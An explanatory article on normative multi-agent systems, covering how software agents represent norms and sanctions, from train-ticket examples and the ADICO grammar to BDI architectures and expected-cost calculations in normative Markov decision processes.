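# Normative agents: software that weighs norms and sanctions before it acts

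## What makes a software agent normative

A normative agent is a software agent that stores the norms that apply to it, can break them, and can work out the consequences of breaking them. Most research on these agents comes from the field of normative multi-agent systems, which combines artificial intelligence with legal theory, sociology and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission). Programmers in the field also call them "norm-aware agents".

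A multi-agent system consists of several software agents acting in a shared environment, such as an electronic marketplace. The agents may have different owners with different aims. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues) calls such agents autonomous because each pursues its own objectives, and heterogeneous because outsiders may not know how an agent works inside. The marketplace's operator still wants it to function as a whole. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the difficulty of keeping the system efficient while respecting its members' autonomy. Central control sacrifices autonomy, whereas norms are an attempt to preserve a good deal of both autonomy and efficiency.

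### The passenger and the ticket

One example is a passenger agent whose goal is to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, share a ride, drive, or take the train, and anyone who takes the train must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues build a programming method around this case, and other authors in the field also often use trains and tickets as an example.

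The ticket rule is a norm, meaning a rule about what an agent must or must not do in given circumstances, which the agent is able to break. A norm that requires something, such as holding a ticket, is an obligation, and one that forbids something, such as making phone calls on the train, is a prohibition. Riding without a ticket is a violation, and the fine is a sanction, a response meant to leave the violator worse off. The enforcer, which may be an inspector, a program or the other passengers, watches for violations and imposes sanctions. Inspectors miss people, so the passenger also faces a detection probability, the chance that the enforcer notices a given violation.

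Sanctions tend to depend on further norms. The passenger ought to pay the fine, but it may refuse to do that too. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the formal analysis of institutions, adds a further norm to the example, under which a guard should put the passenger off the train if it refuses to pay. Winikoff and colleagues note that such a chain ends only where somebody can force the punishment on the violator. Removal from the train could plausibly end the chain, since it doesn't require the passenger's consent.

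### Gates and inspectors

A station can deal with ticketless travel by installing a gate that opens only for a valid ticket. This is regimentation, which means designing the system so that a violation is impossible. The station can instead let everybody through and send inspectors, which is a form of enforcement because violations remain possible but are detected and sanctioned.

Dastani and colleagues wrote a small program for an underground station that enforces one norm with a fine and another by blocking the action. The passenger starts outside both the platform and the train, without a ticket, and can enter the platform, buy a ticket or board. After each action, the program updates the facts of the environment and checks them against two rules. Under the first, standing on the platform without a ticket is a violation, and the program fines the passenger ten euros. The second concerns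 being in the train without a ticket. The programming language excludes that state, so an attempt to board without a ticket does not execute. The designer chooses which treatment each norm receives. An earlier version of the example in the same paper imposes a higher fine for ticketless boarding instead of blocking it.

This station is simpler than a real one because the program observes every action and automatically fines every violation. The passengers don't need to be able to reason about norms, since the program applies the rules even to a passenger whose code contains nothing about tickets. A system can therefore have norms, violations and sanctions without containing any normative agents.

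Some software relies on gates alone. Dastani and colleagues describe ISLANDER, a framework for specifying electronic institutions, and AMELI, the platform that runs them, as systems in which agents can never violate a norm. Nobody has to find violators or collect penalties from them. However, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small controlled environments. Their examples include a driverless taxi that exceeds a 50 km/h limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that disobeys the command to walk forward because it has detected a car running the red light. A built-in speed limiter would prevent the taxi from speeding in an emergency as well as recklessly. The designer could add exceptions for emergencies and other cases, but only for those somebody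 had thought of beforehand.

Regimentation also requires more control than the operator of an open system has. *Governing Governance* points out that someone must be able to program the agent directly or build a barrier around it. When agents come from many owners, the operator cannot rewrite them and can only use barriers, which suit prohibitions much better than obligations. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) explains that an environment can block a forbidden action, but preventing the violation of an obligation would mean making the agent act, and an autonomous agent decides for itself whether to act. For example, a seller can withhold goods until the money arrives but cannot make the buyer pay. Even an operator with complete power over the environment would therefore need incentives for a large class of norms. This fits the judgement in *Norm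 Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible.

Physical gates are less reliable than the textbook contrast suggests. Andrighetto and colleagues remark that a determined traveller can break a metro barrier and ride for free, so the barrier prevents most violations but not all. Checking people individually at gates also creates queues, which is why Dastani and colleagues leave such checks out of their simulated station.

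Making violations impossible also deprives a designer of evidence about whether a norm is a good one. If agents keep breaking a norm, it may be a bad one, and Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that a system could respond by letting its agents vote on whether to change or withdraw it. Slavkovik and colleagues worry most about replacing norms with constraints where people are involved. People are easier to constrain in a digital environment than in the physical world, so it is tempting to make this replacement as soon as an activity goes online, but they think it can infringe basic rights and reduce safety. Boella and colleagues take a more technical objection from Meyer and Wieringa, which is that a specification that treats illegal behaviour as impossible has no instructions for handling it when it occurs.

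Enforcement can also fail. Inspectors may catch too few violators, agents may find ways to block a sanction, and two obligations may conflict so that the agent must break one. A barrier is still the better choice when it is feasible and a single violation would be ruinous. Most of the arguments above concern norms for which an occasional violation is tolerable or even welcome, as in the ticket example.

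### Passengers with and without norms

The effect of enforcement depends on how the passenger agent is programmed. Suppose first that its program contains nothing about tickets, which is the baseline Winikoff and colleagues use. If the agent chooses by cost, it prefers the train to the car because the train looks free, and it violates the norm without any information that the norm exists. Slavkovik and colleagues reserve the word "disobedience" for intentional violations, so in their usage this passenger never disobeys. The operator could multiply the fine by ten and the agent would still ride without a ticket, since the fine plays no part in its choice.

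Suppose a programmer has written "buy a ticket" into every plan that involves a train. This agent complies perfectly, which is enough for many purposes. But its code contains the step without the reason for it. If the ticket machine is out of order, the plan fails and the agent cannot consider whether to travel anyway. If the operator starts letting older passengers travel free outside peak hours, an older passenger keeps paying. If the operator adds a norm, such as requiring holders of concession tickets to carry proof of entitlement, someone has to find and rewrite each plan it affects.

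Storing norms explicitly solves part of this problem. Winikoff and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Meneguzzi and Luck, in which an agent adds a goal for each obligation and suppresses the plans that a prohibition rules out. The agent still cannot decide to violate a norm, so its compliance is as automatic as before.

A normative passenger must also represent the ticket norm as data, separately from its plans, and recognise when the norm applies. It must be able to consider travelling without a ticket and work out the consequences of each option, including the fine. Winikoff and colleagues list three things such an agent can do that others cannot. It can violate a norm knowingly, add steps to a plan in order to comply, and switch to a different plan because the norm makes the original less attractive. In their demonstration, the norm stayed the same while the agent's priorities and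 the price of driving varied. An agent that cared about sustainability and regarded the fare as money well spent on a public good bought a ticket. When the agent had the same concern for sustainability but disliked such spending and perceived the fine as low, it rode without a ticket. When driving became cheap enough, the agent took the car.

The agent that drives does so because of the ticket norm, but it has neither obeyed nor violated that norm, and no inspector will record anything about it. Anyone who judges a norm by counting violations will miss this effect. The demonstration is a single worked scenario, which shows that one design can produce all of these behaviours but does not test how such agents fare in a large system.

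Researchers disagree about what a normative system requires of its agents. Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as one whose agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and whose normative systems specify how far the agents can modify those norms. They add that the definition assumes nothing about how an agent works internally. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish a strong reading, which requires explicit norms in both the agents and the system, from a weak one, which requires norms only in the overall specification. They report an argument for the strong reading, which is that without it any requirement in a specification could count as a norm, making the notion trivial. The weak reading is useful chiefly for checking whether a finished system complies with a body of rules. Only the strong reading suits an agent that weighs sanctions before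 acting, because such an agent must represent what it weighs.

### The 1999 architecture

In early work, norms were closer to built-in restrictions. In 1992, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that designers give agents "social laws", constraints on behaviour such as a rule about which side robots keep to when they meet. The robots followed the law but could not reason about it, which may be enough for passing each other in a corridor.

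Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur took a different approach in *Deliberate Normative Agents*, presented at a workshop in 1999 and published in 2000. They start from the claim that norms are useful in societies of agents and that "intelligent" norm violation can be useful too. Their architecture lets agents communicate norms to one another and adopt them. An adopted norm serves as a meta-goal, a goal about the agent's own processing, and influences which goals and plans the agent generates and which of them it selects.

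The ticket norm can affect the passenger's decision at four points. It can give rise to a new goal, holding a ticket. The agent then weighs this goal against others, such as saving money or arriving on time. If it chooses the ticket, it needs a plan that includes buying one, and if buying tickets is a nuisance, it may prefer a plan that doesn't involve a train. A norm built in as a constraint would act only at the end of this sequence, by ruling out forbidden actions.

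Later architectures kept the idea but arranged the components differently. One, BOID (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires), separates obligations from desires, partly for a logical reason. A passenger may want to keep its money but be obliged to spend it on the fare. If both demands were in a single set of statements, the set would contradict itself, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Keeping them in separate components makes the conflict visible and lets the designer specify which takes priority, so that an agent is selfish if it always favours its desires or dutiful if it always favours its obligations.

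### The decision loop

The work of a normative agent falls into a loop of five steps: recognise, estimate, choose, act and learn.

To recognise a norm, the agent compares the norm's conditions with its beliefs about its own situation. For a norm requiring a train ticket, it checks whether it is a paying passenger about to ride a train. If tickets are sold online, the agent can check at any time before boarding. If only the station sells them, an agent that waits until it is on board can no longer comply. Winikoff and colleagues therefore let the programmer decide, from knowledge of the domain, where in a plan the check belongs.

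Estimating means working out what the agent would lose by complying, namely the fare and perhaps some time, and what it could lose by violating, which depends on the fine, the probability of detection and any other consequences, such as a loss of reputation. An economist would multiply the size of the fine by its likelihood, but Winikoff and colleagues say only that the agent combines them "in some way", on the grounds that people seldom do the multiplication.

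The agent then chooses among its options, including any that avoid the norm altogether, and acts. It may have to start the process again if it runs into a problem, such as a broken ticket machine that makes it harder to comply.

A normative agent can also use experience to revise its beliefs about norms and their enforcement. A passenger that has ridden without a ticket for a month and met no inspector has reason to lower its estimate of the detection probability. One that sees an inspector fine another traveller for something it had thought harmless has reason to suspect a norm it hadn't been told about. In *Normative Deliberation in Graded BDI Agents*, Criado, Argente and Botti count the ability to acquire new norms among the marks of a normative agent, along with explicit knowledge of norms and autonomous deliberation about compliance. Many designs lack this ability. In the method of Winikoff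 and colleagues, for example, the programmer supplies the norms in advance, and norms that change while the agent is running are left to future work.

Most normative architectures descend from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the underlying account of human practical reasoning in the 1980s, and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned it into a basis for software in 1991. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals (the "desires") and a library of ready-made plans. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, a context condition under which it is usable, and a body of steps, which may include further goals. The plan "drive to work", for example, has the condition that the agent has a car. When a goal comes up, the agent commits to a plan whose condition holds, and that plan becomes an intention. The agent then carries out the steps while updating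 its beliefs with new information. A designer can add norms to such an agent by giving it plans for complying and for violating, and a way of preferring one to the other. Standard BDI platforms do not simulate a course of action before starting it, so an agent that must avoid some state of affairs, such as being on a train without a ticket, may be unable to tell that its plan leads there.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has the foresight built in and demands a great deal of information in return. It describes a problem by a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward that comes with it. A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value $V(s)$ of being in state $s$ under the best policy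 satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for action $a$, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. A sanction fits in without special machinery. Boarding without a ticket leads with some probability to a state in which the passenger has to pay a fine, the fine is a negative reward, and the equation carries its cost back to the moment of boarding. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, study selfish norm-aware agents in a setting of this probabilistic kind, where enforcement is itself a matter of chance and stricter enforcement costs the enforcer more. For the passenger, the trouble lies in filling in $P$ and $R$. It would need a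 figure for how often inspectors come round, and inspectors do not usually publish one.

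## How norms and sanctions are written for an agent

Before a software agent can weigh breaking a norm, it needs to know whom the norm binds, what it requires, when it applies and what follows a violation. A regular traveller who sees the sign "Valid tickets only" in a railway carriage already knows who needs a ticket, at what point in the journey, and roughly what an inspector will do about a missing one, but an agent has only what its programmers wrote down.

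### The ticket norm in five parts

The usual template comes from political science. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), broke the statements that govern people's behaviour into components, whose initials give the format its name, ADICO. Winikoff and colleagues write the ticket norm in it like this:

| Part | What it holds | The ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the norm binds | anyone who is a passenger of public transport |
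| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | an action or a state of affairs | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when or where the norm applies | when riding public transport |
| Or else | what follows a violation | pay a fine |

In the original grammar, a statement with all five parts is a rule, and one without the "or else" is a norm, such as a notice asking office workers to clean the shared microwave. Agent programmers call both norms, but only the five-part kind includes a penalty for the agent to weigh.

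Conditions are often too vague for a program. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020), a manual for analysing policy documents with a revised version of the grammar, treats a missing condition as "under all conditions". This convention is reasonable for a human analyst, but an agent following it would refuse to phone from the platform if a rail operator forgot to write that its ban on phone calls applies only in the quiet carriage.

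A condition may be stated but still be vague. "When riding public transport" leaves it unclear whether waiting on the platform counts, and in the simulated station of Dastani and colleagues, standing on the platform without a ticket was already a violation. Frantz and Siddiki also distinguish activation conditions, which determine whether a norm applies, from execution constraints, which limit how the agent may carry out the action. A single condition field can mix the two. In one of their examples, farmers may sell their produce under the organic label (an execution constraint) if they have applied for certification (the activation condition).

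Some of the vagueness is in the attributes. Winikoff and colleagues refine their program by redefining "passenger" as anyone aged at least five who is either under 65 or travelling at peak time. This is convenient because the norm itself doesn't change, but it also means that two agents with the same five-part statement could disagree about who owes a ticket.

A single "or else" is also a problem when different violations of a norm may bring different fines. A traveller entitled to a concession fare can break the rules by buying no ticket, or by buying a concession ticket and leaving the concession card at home. Winikoff and colleagues suppose that inspectors might be more lenient about the forgotten card, so their agent needs a separate estimate of the fine for each case.

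A norm's aim can be an action, such as buying a ticket, or a state of affairs, such as having one. The distinction matters most for prohibitions, because a standard BDI agent does not look ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest replacing "must not be on the train without a ticket" with "must not board without a ticket", which the agent can check just before it acts. They admit that the two are not equivalent. A passenger whose ticket expires halfway through the journey violates the original prohibition but not the replacement.

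### Who carries out the "or else"

In the ticket norm, "pay a fine" is shorthand for another norm. Frantz and Siddiki make such connections explicit by treating "or else" as a link between two complete statements, each with its own actor. In their example, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke the farmers' certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifiers' accreditation.

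Each of these statements addresses a different party. A farmer thinking of breaking the rules has to predict what the certifier will do, which depends in turn on what the department might do to the certifier. Because the department "may" act, a certifier who ignores a violation only risks a penalty. The notation sets no limit on the length of such a chain.

Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, distinguish sanctions by who acts after a violation. An active sanction is what the violator must do to make amends, and a passive sanction is what others may do to the violator. Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. If a set time passes without a bid, the auctioneer must announce a lower price within a fixed number of seconds. If it fails, it must pay a fine by a further deadline. Meanwhile, the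 auction system gains the authority to announce the price itself and to lower the auctioneer's public reputation.

An auctioneer considering a violation should treat these consequences differently. It can decide later whether to pay the fine. Paying extinguishes the violation, and not paying makes it "irrecoverable". The auctioneer doesn't control the loss of reputation, which is also uncertain in principle because Fornara and Colombetti distinguish the authority to punish from an obligation to do so. A designer who wants punishment to follow can add a norm obliging the enforcer to act, but the enforcer may violate that norm too.

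Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where the chain stops, which means leaving some violations unpunished. They also think it would be unreasonable to send an agent into an open system unless certain violations were sure to be punished. They therefore make the system itself the last enforcer, as a special agent that follows its specification and makes no decisions of its own. This agent can force the punishment on the violator, as the end of a chain requires, so the last link is regimentation even in a system that otherwise relies on enforcement. It can only use penalties within the system's power, such as withdrawing an authorisation or expelling the violator. Taking a fine from an outside bank account would need someone else's cooperation.

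### Deadlines and detachment

ADICO has no separate place for a deadline, and an agent that must fit a duty around its other plans needs one. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write a conditional obligation as

$$\langle c,\; O(\iota, o),\; d,\; s\rangle$$

If condition $c$ holds in the current state of the environment, agent $\iota$ must bring about a state in which $o$ is true before deadline $d$. Otherwise the organisation imposes the sanction $s$, which is itself a change to the environment. Their example concerns a scientific conference:

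$$\langle \mathit{collect} \wedge \mathit{pidA}_{r_i},\; O(r_i, \mathit{pidRev}),\; \mathit{notify},\; \mathit{BL}_{r_i}\rangle$$

When the conference is collecting reviews and the organisers have assigned paper $\mathit{pid}$ to reviewer $r_i$, that reviewer must return the review before the notification phase begins or be blacklisted. The ticket norm fits the same form: if the agent is on the platform, it must hold a ticket before the train leaves or owe a fine. A program can test every part of this version, unlike the condition "when riding public transport".

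The sanction in the tuple is a state of affairs and has no numerical value. Alechina and colleagues assume that an agent can rank sanctions, but not that it can measure them on a common scale. For example, late reviews for AAMAS, a leading conference on software agents, may rank as more damaging than late reviews for an informal workshop. The agent cannot determine whether one late AAMAS review is as bad as two late workshop reviews, so it cannot add up the penalties for each option when it has time for only some of the work. An agent written in N-2APL, the programming language for which they devised this notation, has to make such choices by ranking alone.

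The tuple is a general rule, so it doesn't specify which reviewer must return which review, or the exact time it is due. Suppose that the organisers assign paper 17 to reviewer 4 while reviews are being collected. The rule's condition is now true, so reviewer 4 must return the review of paper 17 by five o'clock on Friday or go on the blacklist. Deriving this specific duty from the general rule is called detachment. The duty omits the condition, which has already been met, and replaces the vague deadline "before notification" with an exact time.

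In their model, Alechina and colleagues assume for simplicity that the organisation detaches the obligation and sends it to the agent as a message, so the reviewer never has to search the conference rules for those that apply. A passenger on a real train gets no such message and has to detach the obligation itself.

Fornara and Colombetti explain that a designer needs both stages because someone writing the norms of an auction house does not know which agents will take part, or when the events that trigger each norm will occur. The norms therefore refer to roles, such as "auctioneer", and to types of event. While the auction runs, each triggering event creates a commitment for the agent in the relevant role. An auctioneer that has to lower the price six times acquires six commitments, and the system can record that it kept five and violated one. Each commitment also has a creditor, the only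 agent with authority to cancel it.

Alechina and colleagues apply an obligation's sanction once and a prohibition's sanction at every breach. A reviewer who misses the deadline incurs the sanction once. But if the conference prohibits papers of more than eight pages and rejects them unread, an author who submits three overlong papers gets three rejections. This is because a detached obligation can fail only when its deadline arrives, whereas a prohibition stays in force after a breach, so the agent can breach it again.

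If a reviewing agent weighs only sanctions, the obligation gives it no further reason to write the review once the deadline has passed. A review that is three weeks late brings no heavier sanction than one that is an hour late. Organisers who still want late reviews need another norm with a second deadline.

Prohibitions are also harder to monitor. To establish that an agent has not done something during a period, Fornara and Colombetti make a closure assumption: any action missing from the system's records did not happen. A breach that is not recorded therefore goes unpunished.

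### Separating sanctions from norms

The conference's tuple ties one sanction to one norm, so every late reviewer goes on the blacklist, including one who was in hospital. The organisers could write a separate tuple for each kind of case, but each would repeat the same obligation with a different sanction.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) extends NPL, a normative programming language that represented sanctions as further obligations. In the extended version, NPL(s), sanction rules are defined separately from norms, and a norm refers to a sanction rule by name.

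An NPL(s) norm has an activation condition and a consequence. A typical consequence is `obligation(a, m, g, d)`, where `a` is the agent, `m` is a condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain active, `g` is the goal the agent must achieve, and `d` is the deadline. For example, if the operator cancels a train, a duty to hold a ticket for it could lapse without any violation. An obligation therefore ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, and the norm can list sanction rules for each outcome. Each sanction rule has a condition and specifies the sanction's target and content.

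Yan and colleagues give an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Because a value of 20 exceeds a threshold of 5, a norm obliges Alice to bring about a certain state within three seconds, and Alice fails. As there is no sign that Alice is in an emergency, the sanction rule produces a fine of 20. Another norm then obliges Bob to apply the fine within two seconds, multiplied by a factor, currently 10, so Alice is due to lose 200. If Bob fails to apply it, a further rule produces a sanction that removes Bob from the system.

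The emergency exception is part of the sanction rule, not the norm. An agent that breaks its obligation in an emergency still commits a violation, but it receives no sanction. This is a simple way to handle a driverless taxi that speeds to hospital, since the speed limit needs no list of exceptions.

However, this separation makes it harder for the agent to estimate the fine. Alice's norm contains no figure for it, and the sanction rule gives 20. Alice would also have to know Bob's norm and the current value of the factor to arrive at 200. The language only derives the fact that a fine is due, so an agent or some part of the environment has to read that fact and act on it.

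### The agent that imposes the sanction

Yan and colleagues built the language into a BDI agent on the JaCaMo platform. The agent's "De Jure" store contains the norms and sanction rules, and its "De Facto" store records which sanctions the agent chose, whether it applied them and how well they worked.

The design follows the model of the sanctioning process in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016), by Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues. A Detector notices behaviour that the norms regulate. An Evaluator uses both stores to judge whether the behaviour complies and to select a sanction, which an Executor applies. A Controller then checks whether the sanction had any effect, and a Legislator revises the norms and sanctions from experience. In the JaCaMo version, the language's interpreter acts as the Detector. The other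 capabilities are ordinary plans, so a designer can give an agent only some of them. *Gavel*, by Lima, Nardin and Sichman, presents a framework with the same aim that lets agents decide which sanction is most appropriate.

The case study is myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yoghurt and milk. A valve agent estimates how fast the liquid will flow and opens the valve accordingly. The estimate can be wrong because liquids differ in viscosity and residue clogs the valve. A unit agent, which runs the filling station, is obliged to fill each bottle to within a given range. After each bottle, it updates its assessment of the valve agent based on the size of the error and the valve's past behaviour.

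If that assessment falls below a threshold, the unit agent orders the valve agent to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, it orders the valve to clean itself. A plant agent supervises the filling stations in a similar way. It can lower its assessment of a unit agent, and after five consecutive violations it can stop sending that agent orders or call for a human to repair the station.

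Unlike the conference's blacklist, this enforcer has a graded set of responses. Its method of choosing among them is still simple: it compares an assessment and a count with fixed thresholds. Yan and colleagues left out the Controller and the Legislator, so nothing in the plant replaces a sanction that doesn't work, and they assumed that every Executor obeys. They report no measurements and leave trials on the real plant to future work.

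The valve agent is also an odd target for punishment. It has only the Executor capability, so it carries out sanctions without weighing them in advance. Cleaning a clogged valve looks more like maintenance than deterrence. The case study therefore shows how an agent can impose sanctions, but it has no agent that changes its behaviour to avoid them.

### Kinds of sanction

The examples so far include three broad kinds of loss. A fine is a material loss, a lower public rating is a reputational one, and removal from the system, or from the list of stations that receive orders, takes away options. Fornara and Colombetti add the loss of a role or an authorisation to this last group. They also point out that sanctions can have purposes besides deterrence, such as compensating the injured party or protecting the system from a repeat of the violation.

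An agent has to estimate the loss from each kind of sanction differently. A fine of 50 euros costs the same whatever the agent does next. The harm from a bad rating depends on how many future partners will look at it, and the harm from expulsion depends on what the agent still wanted to do in the system. A seller about to leave a marketplace for good loses little from a lifetime ban, so a designer can't rely on expulsion to deter agents that are about to leave.

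Nardin and colleagues define sanctions more broadly, as positive or negative reactions to either complying with or violating an expectation, so rewards count as sanctions too. When an agent chooses between complying and violating, a bonus of ten for complying changes the comparison by the same amount as a fine of ten for violating, although the operator pays the bonus and collects the fine.

A sanction may also be formal or informal. Social Capital Research's *Informal Sanctions* calls a sanction informal when the person imposing it has no official enforcement role and doesn't use the official system. An inspector's fine is formal, while other passengers' stares are informal. Both types can cause the same kind of loss. For example, a reviewer's reputation can be damaged formally by a conference's blacklist or informally by colleagues who quietly stop recommending the reviewer.

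Informal sanctions tend to go unstated because nobody is responsible for writing them down. In the ADICO version of the ticket norm, the "or else" lists only a fine. Winikoff and colleagues add a loss of reputation when they describe the option of violating the norm, but the programmer has to supply that from general knowledge. They also observe that implementations of social commitments, meaning what one agent has undertaken to do for another, typically include no sanction at all, so the agent has no penalty to weigh against the benefit of breaking a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti address this by adding fields for active and passive sanctions to each commitment.

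ADICO, the tuple and NPL(s) all record what should follow a violation, but not the probability that the enforcer will detect it. Winikoff and colleagues include that probability in the agent's estimate of the fine. In their program, a ticket costs 1 and the anticipated fine is 1.5. If the operator doubled the number of inspectors, the norm would stay the same, but somebody would have to change the 1.5.

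## Calculating the expected cost of a violation

An agent can store the size of a fine and the probability of having to pay it as separate numbers, rather than as a single expected fine such as 1.5. It can then update either number independently and calculate how rare inspectors must be before a ticket costs more than the expected fine.

### A ticket for 3 and a fine of 60

Suppose a ticket costs 3 and the fine is 60. If the detection probability is $p$, riding without a ticket costs $60p$ on average, so a rider who cares only about money should violate the norm when

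$$60p<3,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\tfrac{3}{60}=5\%.$$

At a detection probability of 4%, the average fine per trip is 2.40, and the rider saves 0.60 per trip by violating the norm. At 6%, the rider loses 0.60 per trip. An operator who doubled the fine from 60 to 120 could halve the number of inspections without changing this rider's calculation.

Many sanctions also have consequences over time. Suppose the operator also bars a fare dodger from the next five trips, each worth 7 to a paying rider (the journey is worth 10 and the ticket costs 3). An encounter with an inspector now costs $60+5\times 7=95$, and the threshold falls to $3/95$, or about 3.2%. This values a trip next week the same as a trip today. If each later trip counted for 10% less than the one before, the ban would cost about 26 instead of 35, and the threshold would be 3.5%.

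A rider that considers only the fine makes the wrong choice when the chance of being caught is between 3.2% and 5%. At 4%, it expects to save 0.60 per trip by not buying a ticket, but the violation costs 3.80 on average once the ban is included, which is more than the price of the ticket.

A wrong belief about $p$ can be more expensive. A rider who believes the detection probability is 2% expects to pay 1.20 in fines per trip and rides without a ticket. If the true figure is 8%, the average fine is 4.80, so the rider loses 1.80 per trip compared with buying a ticket. Including the ban, the loss is 4.60. A rider who believes 8% when the truth is 2% also loses 1.80 per trip, counting only the fine, because it pays 3 to avoid an average fine of 1.20. A rider who believes 10% when the truth is 30% loses nothing, because it still makes the right choice and buys a ticket.

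### Norms as sets of states

The ban already complicates this calculation, because the value of the five lost trips depends on how the rider would have travelled on them, which in turn depends on the risk of detection. A Markov decision process can handle such dependencies because it assigns each state a value based on what the agent can still do from there. Fagundes and several co-authors added norms, sanctions and detection probabilities to the model and called the result a normative Markov decision process (NMDP).

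In their 2014 study of what enforcement costs the enforcer, Fagundes and colleagues define a norm as

$$\langle \delta,\,X,\,E,\,\sigma\rangle,\qquad \sigma=\langle\rho,\varphi\rangle.$$

Here $\delta$ is either "obligation" or "prohibition", $X$ is the set of states in which the norm applies, and $E$ is the subset of those states that the norm requires or forbids. An agent violates a prohibition when it is in a state in $E$, and an obligation when it is in a state in $X$ but outside $E$. The sanction $\sigma$ consists of $\rho$, a function that gives the penalty for a violation in each state, and $\varphi$, which gives the state into which the enforcer then moves the violator.

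For the ticket norm, $X$ contains every state in which the rider is on a train, and $E$ contains those in which it also holds a valid ticket. The norm is an obligation, so the rider violates it in any state where it is on a train without a valid ticket. The penalty is 60, and the forced change of state puts the rider on the platform with five barred trips on its record. For a ban on phone calls in the quiet carriage, $X$ would contain the states in which the rider sits in that carriage, and $E$ those in which it is also on the phone.

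A detection function $D(q,s)$ gives the probability that the enforcer notices a violation of norm $q$ in state $s$. It can vary between states, so the model can include an inspector who works only at rush hour. It also applies at each step the agent spends in a violating state. Suppose a journey has three stages and the rider has a 2% chance of meeting an inspector on each. The chance of at least one meeting is $1-0.98^3$, or about 5.9%. A rider who compared the 2% with the 5% threshold would travel without a ticket, although the expected fine for the whole journey is about 3.50. The forced change of state also matters here, because without it the rider would stay on the train after the first fine and might have to pay two more.

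### A second copy of the world

An earlier design shows how an agent can turn such a norm into a decision. Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, proposed it in 2010 for a self-interested agent. The agent starts with an ordinary MDP that describes its world without any norms, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the norms that it is prepared to consider violating. Selecting a norm does not commit the agent to breaking it.
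2. It makes a copy of the original MDP for each selected norm.
3. It writes the sanction's effects into the copy. One table makes actions available or unavailable in particular states, and another changes the probabilities of where actions lead. In the copy for the ticket norm, the rider could not board a train until the ban ran out.
4. It prevents violations of the norms it did not select. If such a norm prohibits an action in some state, the agent deletes that action from the state. If the norm requires an action, the agent deletes all the others.
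5. It connects the original to the copies. Suppose a violating action $a$ in state $s$ used to lead to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. It now leads to $s'$ in the original with probability $(1-P)\,T(s,a,s')$, and to the corresponding state in the copy with probability $P\,T(s,a,s')$, where $P$ is the detection probability.
6. It solves the combined MDP for the policy with the highest expected reward.

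Suppose a train breaks down on one journey in ten and the detection probability is 4%. Boarding without a ticket then has four possible outcomes. The rider arrives undetected with probability 0.864, arrives with a sanction with probability 0.036, breaks down undetected with probability 0.096, and breaks down with a sanction with probability 0.004.

If $V$ is the value of a state in the original and $V^c$ the value of its counterpart in the copy, the expected cost of the sanction is

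$$\gamma\,P\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[V(s')-V^c(s')\big].$$

The expected cost of a violation is the detection probability multiplied by how much worse off the sanction leaves the agent. With no discounting ($\gamma=1$) and a difference of 95, it is $95P$, as in the ticket calculation. Solving the whole MDP also calculates the difference, so the agent does not have to supply it. For example, if the detection probability is 2%, the best policy is to keep riding without a ticket, and each trip is then worth 8 to the rider, not 7. The ban therefore costs a habitual fare dodger 40, and an encounter with an inspector costs 100 rather than 95. Someone doing the calculation by hand would probably miss this change, though it doesn't alter the decision here.

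Unlike the 2014 sanctions, the 2010 sanctions have no numerical penalty. They change only what the agent can do and where its actions lead, so a designer would have to represent a fine as a move to a state in which the agent has less money. Fagundes and colleagues present this as a strength. Their norms contain no preference values, and the effect of a norm appears in the agent's expected utility. However, the agent must already have a good model of what it can use money for.

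### Contracts and the cost of compliance

An agent can use the same calculation before it agrees to a set of norms. An electronic contract consists largely of obligations with penalties, and Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) argue that a rational agent should estimate a contract's expected utility and the risk of violating it before signing. Their agent finds the best policy under the contract's norms and sanctions, identifies which states violate which norms, and calculates how likely it is to reach those states if it follows that policy. The case study in *Representing and Evaluating Electronic Contracts with Normative Markov Decision Processes* is a simulated aerospace market in which an engine manufacturer weighs sets of contracts with airlines and parts suppliers.

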